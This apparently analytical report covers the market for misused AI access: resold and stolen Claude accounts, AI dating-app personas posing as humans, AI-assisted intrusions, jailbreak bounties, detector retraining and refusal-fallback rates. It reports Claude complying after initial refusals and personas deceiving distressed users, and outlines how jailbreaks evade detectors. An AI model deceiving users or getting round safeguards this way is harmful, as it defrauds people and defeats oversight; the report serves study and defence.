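The Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States and advertised all the profiles as human. About three quarters of those a user saw were AI personas running on Claude. The rest belonged to gig workers, who handled the video calls and social media follows that made the apps look genuine. Users had a limited number of messages and paid for more.

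Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas and about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 for each of the 25,000 people the personas talked to. Some of these people told their supposed match about a serious illness or acute distress, and the persona kept following the script. Anthropic doesn't say how much money they lost.

An ordinary criminal chatbot would have suited this business poorly. At Kriminal's price of ten cents a message, two weeks of conversation would have cost $236,000. In three hours, the studio produced as many messages as the total advertised on Kriminal's home page.

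The studio needed steady, large-scale access to Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Chinese resellers provided this access and let the studio switch to new accounts as needed. They helped it get around regional restrictions and bans more than refusals.

It isn't clear how much fraud the resellers added. The studio already used two other models, one to suggest replies for the gig workers and one to make profile pictures. Without resellers, it could probably have run the personas on an open-weight model, though perhaps less convincingly. The added harm would then be the extra money users spent because Claude was more engaging to talk to, which nobody has measured.

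*Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that average underground prices for AI account credentials had more than doubled by September. Criminal demand for this kind of access seems to be growing, although prices could also have risen because the accounts have become harder to steal.

Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' messages to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic logins, which it sold to other resellers. This is worse than the fake offers that forum members complained about, because customers lose their accounts as well as their money.

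Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers as training data. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime used conversations bought from such vendors. Income from these sales could explain some of the steep discounts on resold access. Someone who buys from a reseller to avoid the provider's attention may therefore be giving their requests to more companies.

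### A political hacker who needed no seller

In the spring of 2026, one French-speaking person used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks, along with the software companies that served them. Anthropic says the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacker had built a program to search public software packages for keys that developers had left in them by mistake.

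At least 14 of the 42 organisations the hacker tracked suffered a break-in. The stolen data totalled 12 to 26 gigabytes and included lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from children. One platform for managing political campaigns lost about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions.

The hacker then combined this material with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and built a search engine on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people connected to the targeted political movement. Anthropic calls this one of the clearest cases it has seen of AI-assisted programming used in a mass attack on privacy.

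The campaign also relied on free software. Anthropic says the hacker used publicly available frameworks like PentAGI, which coordinates AI agents during an attack or a security test. The keys were stolen, and Claude helped write the rest of the software. Anthropic doesn't mention the hacker buying a jailbreak or a criminal chatbot.

This case shows that a serious attacker can do without sellers. But someone who couldn't build a program to find keys could buy a key, as Trim said he did for $4. Buying keys would also have saved this hacker some work.

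Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI can turn low-level activists into advanced attackers. That may be right, but it reveals little about what this person could do beforehand. Someone who builds a key scanner and exploits a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, may already have been a good programmer, or Claude may have done most of the difficult work. How many other people could do the same depends partly on which is true.

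The report uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm people cause with AI than they would without it. Added harmful use instead compares what people do with paid tools to what they would do with free ones. Claude could therefore have given the hacker a great deal of uplift even if the jailbreak trade added no harmful use.

The Iranian developer in the table needed even less, using free Claude accounts to work on spyware that recorded typing, took screenshots and collected saved passwords. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards performed less consistently on the rest. The developer used Claude to build and test the spyware but not to attack people with it, so Anthropic had limited evidence of what happened next.

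The Russian-speaking spies were the most capable attackers in the table, and Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking them to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. They targeted more than 20 organisations, and in one North African country they took more than 300,000 national identity records. They had their own malware and phishing software, and AI agents that rebuilt the malware when security products detected it. A group like this has little use for a subscription chatbot with a hidden jailbreak. But Anthropic doesn't say how the group got its Claude accounts, and Russia is another country where the company offers no service, so a reseller may have been involved.

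### A seller whose customers didn't need AI

One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, a French speaker who used the name "frkoo", ran a shop for stolen payment cards. Frkoo also broke into companies, mostly using passwords and keys left inside apps. Ten rented servers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for these credentials. The useful ones were sorted into more than 100 types and sent to a Telegram group.

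Customers could buy from the shop inside Telegram. They got a card number with the owner's personal details and could see victims' addresses on an interactive map. Frkoo also offered a searchable collection of leaked French data, including about 400,000 telecoms company records that contained bank account details. The web address imitated that of the French national police, apparently as a joke or branding.

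Anthropic found that frkoo had kept developing the shop with AI, using a key stolen from one of the group's victims. The shop's buyers could commit fraud with data that somebody else had stolen and organised, without having to steal a key, write a jailbreak or use a model themselves.

A jailbreak tool with very few users could do a lot of damage if some of them supplied other criminals, so counting users could understate its effect. If frkoo had bought a jailbreak and used it to build the shop, the jailbreak's seller would have had one customer, but the harm would have included every fraud committed with the shop's cards.

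Other sellers have used AI in similar ways. Anthropic mentions a Telegram bot from 2025 that wrote dating-app messages for scammers. Its August 2025 report also covered the ransomware seller, another AI-powered card shop, and services that created fake identities. Each of these products did more of the work of a crime for the buyer than a chatbot does.

It's hard to say how much of this trade AI created. Criminals were selling ransomware and stolen cards long before ChatGPT, and Anthropic acknowledges that stealing data and reselling access also predate AI. Anthropic gives no sales figures for frkoo's shop. AI may have made the shop possible, or it may only have made it slicker and quicker to build.

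According to SecurityWeek, a criminal group called TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass password theft campaign in less than six hours. Two of the group's malicious programs are now publicly available, so others can benefit from its work without paying, much like the forum beginners who use ready-made attack scripts. Google expects others to copy the group's methods.

### How common jailbreak attempts are

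The threat reports describe criminals because their investigators look for criminals. The reports don't show what share of chats are jailbreak attempts, or how many of those attempts come from people who want a rude joke or an explicit story.

The largest set of cases is the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. Automated safeguards found some and human investigators found others. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of the accounts (about 560) were used to write malware or other offensive tools.

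This percentage can't be applied to jailbreak users in general, because every account in the group had already been banned for misuse related to hacking. Many of those accounts would be expected to have asked for malware. The group excluded people who used a jailbreak to write erotica, as well as hackers whom Anthropic failed to notice.

The people described in a provider's misuse report can differ greatly from jailbreak users as a whole. Suppose 10,000 people try a jailbreak in a month, of whom 9,900 want fiction or are curious and 100 want malware. If the provider catches 60 of the 100 and publishes a report on them, the report will cover only people who wanted malware, although such people made up just 1% of those who tried a jailbreak.

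To find the real proportions, researchers would need to take a random sample of conversations, including those that no filter had flagged, and check what each jailbreak attempt asked for. The 2025 study of real conversations doesn't settle this. It found that jailbreak attempts were barely more complex than normal chats, but it compared the text of the messages, not how often people tried.

The providers' own findings suggest that even suspicious users often do harmless things. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also linked nine accounts to a Russian team building software for military drones, but eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Some of Storm-2139's alleged users also did harmless things. These groups are too small and unusual to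 estimate how common harmless use is among suspicious users.

### How the companies choose their cases

Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found. Someone who pastes in a free jailbreak and gets a single phishing email would probably not be included, nor would most of Kriminal's customers. The reports are therefore better evidence of what the most ambitious users can do than of what jailbreak tools usually lead to.

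The subjects each company reports on also depend on what its investigators specialise in. About half of the case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) concern covert influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. So do both cases, one Russian and one Iranian, in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October. The number of propaganda cases may reflect what OpenAI has chosen to publish rather than how common propaganda is compared with fraud.

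The companies also have reputations to protect. A threat report shows customers and governments that the provider is paying attention, and a case that ends with a ban reflects better on the provider than one it never solved. Anthropic does include failures in its reports. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting, and in another it complied over many sessions without anyone intervening.

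Anthropic reports that none of the misuse involved its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of a rival copying a model's abilities, and says these models have stronger safeguards. These conclusions are convenient for the company, even if they are true. People had fewer opportunities to misuse these models, because Mythos isn't available to the general public and Fable is newer than many of the models in the report. The report also wouldn't include misuse that Anthropic didn't detect.

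The published cases are probably also biased towards careless people. Frkoo, for example, exposed the address of one of their servers and the access codes for several Telegram bots. A criminal who made fewer mistakes would have been harder to identify, so might be missing from these cases.

### Accounts, people and wrappers

AI providers organise their records by account, and the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people involved. The Iranian malware developer used accounts registered to 16 separate one-person organisations. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to send its own customers' requests to Claude, and that those customers thought they were talking to Moonshot's model.

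The opposite problem, in which many people use one account, is more relevant to jailbreak tools. Anthropic investigated an account that had sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days and found that it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on poxviruses. Without the investigation, Anthropic might have attributed all the activity to one person.

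A wrapper looks much the same to the provider. If xAI closed Kriminal's account, it could count that as one ban, however many people used the service. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study may therefore represent more than 832 people, because some accounts may have belonged to resellers or wrappers, or fewer, because some criminals had several accounts.

Stolen keys make misuse even harder to trace. The political hacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners, who would at first appear responsible for all of them. The provider has to separate the two sets of requests before it can say how much misuse there was or who committed it.

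### Activity outside a provider's view

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that people may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. In October 2025, OpenAI reported on a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI could see the prompts but not necessarily the videos.

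It is hard for a provider to know what a refusal achieves, because with most users it sees only that a conversation stopped. Anthropic investigated a platform that sold access to AI models to life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to another company's model. Anthropic could see some of this because the platform's developer had used Claude to write much of the code.

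Providers also have trouble finding out what harm resulted. They can see someone write a fraudulent message, but usually not whether anyone replied or lost money. Anthropic says it can't see what happens in influence operations once the material is published, and relies on outside researchers and other companies to find out. Even in the extortion cases, some claims are unconfirmed. The ShinyHunters affiliates said they could remotely control the charging of electric cars at customers' homes, but Anthropic doesn't say that they did.

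The largest gap in AI companies' threat reports is the misuse of open-weight models. If services like Luciferus really run their own models, their users would not appear in any of these reports. Google said in November 2025 that it had no direct way to stop criminals developing their own AI tools, although it monitors the market where they sell them.

A consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system could produce a file on the owner of any phone number without a court order. Anthropic found the consultant and closed the account. But the finished system runs on local models, so the ban didn't affect it, and Anthropic can't see how the intelligence service uses it.

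## How AI companies respond: bounties, retrained detectors and bans

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its top reward for reporting a jailbreak, from $25,000 to $50,000. AI companies buy jailbreaks so they can block them. They also train detectors on jailbreaks shared by others, close accounts, cancel API keys and sue sellers. These measures make the trade harder, but they also cause problems for people who have never used a jailbreak.

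### Rewards for reporting a jailbreak

Most of the rewards are bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. The table combines OpenAI's figure with others from Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) and Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

| Programme | Top reward | What a participant must do |
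|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | $50,000 | Get past the biology safeguards with a universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty | $35,000 | Find a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats |
| Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest | $300,000 in total | Hijack an AI agent with instructions hidden in a web page or other material |
| OpenAI's security bounty | $172,000 | Report an exceptional, critical security flaw |

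A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which preceded the current programme, offered $25,000 for the first one to get answers to five biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering the company's moderation.

Both companies choose participants from applicants and make them sign a non-disclosure agreement. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* adds that Anthropic accepts only people who can show relevant experience. Participants get free access to the model for testing. They may say they took part, but they can't describe a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

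Anthropic raised its maximum bounty for a universal jailbreak from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and found that DeepSeek had no bounty programme, Google's excluded jailbreaks, and Meta's paid only for privacy and security problems.

An ordinary jailbreak is still hard to sell to a provider. According to *OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty*, a guide by the consultancy gend.co, OpenAI's public programme for safety problems also excludes jailbreaks. It would probably pay nothing for a new way to make ChatGPT write phishing emails.

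Few bounty participants win anything. In early 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past eight levels of safeguards on a test version of Claude. HackerOne, the bug bounty company that ran the challenge, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats, or almost 900 each on average. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000, but only one used a clearly universal jailbreak.

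### Bounties compared with illegal sales

A top bounty, such as OpenAI's $50,000, is more than some sellers are known to have made. Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments to WormGPT, and the messages advertised on Kriminal's home page would have been worth between $1,840 and $4,600. Someone selling a $30 jailbreak guide would need almost 1,700 customers to match OpenAI's bounty.

Other sellers may earn more. If each of the 1,000-plus customers that Group-IB attributed to three vendors paid at least $30 a month, those vendors would together take in at least $30,000 a month. They also keep earning as long as the service works, while a bounty hunter gets paid once and then has to find something new.

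But a seller's jailbreak would rarely qualify for a bounty. Criminal customers mostly want phishing messages, malware or explicit material, and any model good enough to produce these will suit them. The two big jailbreak bounties reward defeating some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's strongest safeguards, on a subject few of those customers ask about. Neither company would have paid for the system prompt that Kriminal used with Grok.

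Bounty hunters are also unlikely to be paid much. The $55,000 from the public challenge averages about $162 per participant. Anthropic ran another bounty before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and SecurityWeek reports that people spent over 1,000 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

No study has measured whether bounties draw people away from illegal sales, and it is doubtful that they draw many. A criminal may not want to give a company their name, or may have learned their skills in ways they can't put on an application. In 2023 the most active jailbreak sharers posted their work for free, so many of them were probably after reputation or fun, and bounties that require a non-disclosure agreement take away much of the reputation.

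People who enter contests may never have considered selling to criminals. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the best performer on the company's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at it. The platform's community grew to about 15,000 people. Fredrikson said fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work, because testing AI agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan has responded with beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing.

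Bounties might keep some talented people out of the illegal trade, but they might also teach a few future sellers. A bounty can reduce misuse even if no criminals take part, provided an honest participant finds a jailbreak before a seller does.

### Turning jailbreaks into detectors

A company that knows about a jailbreak can use it to train its filters, which researchers call detectors or classifiers. Piet, Chow and colleagues point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) that retraining a large chatbot is slow and expensive, so its own refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks. But a company can update a detector every week.

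The researchers tested how quickly a detector goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary messages from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, after a manual check rejected roughly two thirds of the candidates. Many of the rejected prompts used role-play to get one particular kind of explicit story.

The other 3,000 came from a simulation based on 76 jailbreaks from the website JailbreakChat. For each day, the researchers drew ten at random. Half the time they favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes, as a novice might, and half the time those gaining votes fastest, as a more experienced user might. They paired each with a different forbidden request.

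Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged for the other nine months. At a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary messages, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% in the final month. By then, people were using jailbreaks unlike those in its training data.

A detector that the researchers retrained every week missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period. Nobody had to label the new messages by hand, because each week's version labelled them and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct. Labelling every message by hand gave the same result.

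The method depends on starting with enough hand-labelled messages and on jailbreaks changing gradually. When the researchers started with one week of hand-labelled messages instead of a month, and allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for a detector trained with continued hand labelling.

Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces many false alarms on a busy service. Suppose a million messages include 1,000 jailbreaks. The retrained detector would catch 997 of them and wrongly flag 999 ordinary messages, so about half of its alarms would be false. In its final month, the unchanged detector would raise as many false alarms but catch 945 jailbreaks.

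These results probably make detection look easier than it is. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks repeat the same 76 texts an average of 39 times each, so the detector had often processed the same text before. A seller's private jailbreak would be harder to catch. The study also left out jailbreaks spread over several messages, and it assumed that nobody was trying to evade the detector.

Two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak were missing from the weekly detector's training data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of those that worked. A second method caught 51% and 79%. It takes messages that produced a harmful answer and tries ten other forbidden requests in place of the original. If the model gives at least five different kinds of harmful answer, the rest of the message is probably a jailbreak.

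*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) still treats how jailbreaks change as a central problem. Its proposed method checks a stream of messages for signs of a new source of jailbreaks, but can't be used to determine whether any one message is a successful jailbreak.

Companies also need people to attack their detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a newer version of the detectors tested in Anthropic's bounty program, warns that developers who rely only on computer-generated tests can end up with a detector that handles those tests well but little else. Ordinary software bugs can also create jailbreaks, however good the detector is.

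### One report and its consequences

A single reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, but with stricter safeguards on biology and hacking so that Anthropic can offer it to the public. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack. The government learned of their report and on 12 June, three days after the release, applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model.

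Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a retrained detector that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new detector also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor because it found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak added very little to what an attacker could already do. Fable 5's customers still lost access for almost three weeks. Another company's researchers reported the jailbreak, so it affected customers without a seller having to put it on the market.

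### Bans, keys and identity checks

Detectors only flag messages, and providers have to decide what to do about the people who send them. Each of the other measures has an obvious weak point:

| Measure | What it can achieve | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | Cuts off a user or a wrapper | People open new accounts |
| Checking identity | Makes new accounts harder to get | A thief can use a verified customer's account |
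| Cancelling keys | Stops any service that uses them | The seller switches to other keys |
| Restricting resellers | Makes anonymous access harder to buy | Resellers can spread their traffic over many accounts |
| Retiring models | Ends every service built on them | Honest customers lose the models too |
| Legal action | Can identify sellers and seize websites | It is slow, and hard to enforce abroad |

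Account bans work best on people who would mind losing their account. A student with years of saved chats may hesitate before pasting in a jailbreak, but someone using a stolen account won't. Closing one account also does little to stop a customer like Moonshot, which used thousands.

The retirement of older models ended three criminal chatbots in 2024. Those models were poor at refusing harmful requests, so retiring them probably did more good than closing the sellers' accounts would have. But a provider can't plan its releases around criminals, and a seller with a working jailbreak can move to the next model. A few sellers have faced legal action, as in Microsoft's lawsuit over Storm-2139.

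Identity checks are becoming more important because the wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is legitimate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that do useful work in security or biomedicine to apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards.

Looser safeguards for verified customers let Anthropic keep strict ones on the public version without refusing every professional. They also make a verified customer's account more attractive to thieves, who wouldn't need a jailbreak. To catch them, Anthropic would have to notice that the account was being used differently, which METR struggled to do when intruders had its key.

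### Wrongly refused requests and other costs

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the detector should then unlock only requests in this margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

When the detector blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The user still gets a reply, though it may be a worse one or another refusal. The published figures show that fallbacks have become less common:

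| Date in 2026 | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | At least 95% of sessions had no fallback |
| August | Fable 5, updated | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The June figure, from SecurityWeek, is an average across users whose experiences differed widely. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biologist would have seen one almost every time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch. The August update let users ask about symptoms and lab results, but Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic admitted that these fallbacks made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

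The November figures come from Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If there were no other kinds of block, an overall fall of 55% would mean that about three quarters of the earlier blocks concerned cybersecurity.

None of these numbers is a rate of wrongful refusals. Readers could calculate that rate only if Anthropic published how many harmless requests its detectors blocked and how many they let through. Blocks could fall because the detectors stop fewer harmless requests or because they let more harmful ones through. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the first explanation is more likely.

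Security workers face restrictions even when they have permission to attack a system. Anthropic said it expected Fable 5 to block activities such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing attack code and hunting for bug bounties, at least until the company could better identify legitimate users. It intended to allow fixing known flaws, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Since September, Fable 5.1 has also let all users search source code for flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

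Refusals like these can help the jailbreak trade, because a tester who can't get verified access has a legitimate reason to pay for an altered model like Abliteration's.

Users also lose some privacy. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users have to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. This gives the company time to look for misuse spread over several conversations, but the requirement applies to all users.

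Some critics objected to Fable 5's restrictions in general. One, quoted in Fortune (2026), wrote that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress and is "net negative for humanity". Others, including the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, focused more on how good the model was.

### How secure the newest models are

The strongest models have become much harder to jailbreak since 2024. In Gray Swan's first contest, in September of that year, participants often needed only minutes to jailbreak models from Chinese labs. Models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever participants usually succeeded within about a day. Fredrikson told Kahn that the labs' models are now substantially more robust. Gray Swan works for several of those labs, but its business also depends on models still having vulnerabilities.

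People still disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. Within days of Fable 5's release, an AI hacker claimed to have broken its safeguards with a prompt. Anthropic said this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, but Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

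The two sides may partly be using different standards. Getting one forbidden answer shows that the safeguards aren't perfect, and Anthropic accepts that they aren't. But the company claimed at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the update and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

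Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale, from 0 to 4 (critical), for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools normally scores 0, however well it works. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now score 0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

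This is close to added harmful use, except that it measures what an attacker could do rather than what attackers actually do. The scale also makes Anthropic's later results easier to interpret. In September, the company reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, though testers may have found less severe ones. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers somewhat more often than other recent Claude models in tests using single harmful requests.

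In April, OpenAI offered a reward for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and in July it was still offering money for one, at twice the amount. The original reward had therefore probably gone unclaimed, although OpenAI may have decided to pay for more than one jailbreak.

Most of these results concern biology and hacking. Anthropic's hacking detectors aren't meant to catch fraud or scams unless malware or another kind of hacking is involved. The messages that the Chinese studio's AI personas sent to dating-app users, for example, would have contained nothing for a hacking detector to flag. Anthropic has separate detectors for some of the subjects that its hacking detectors leave out, but it doesn't say whether fraud is one of them.
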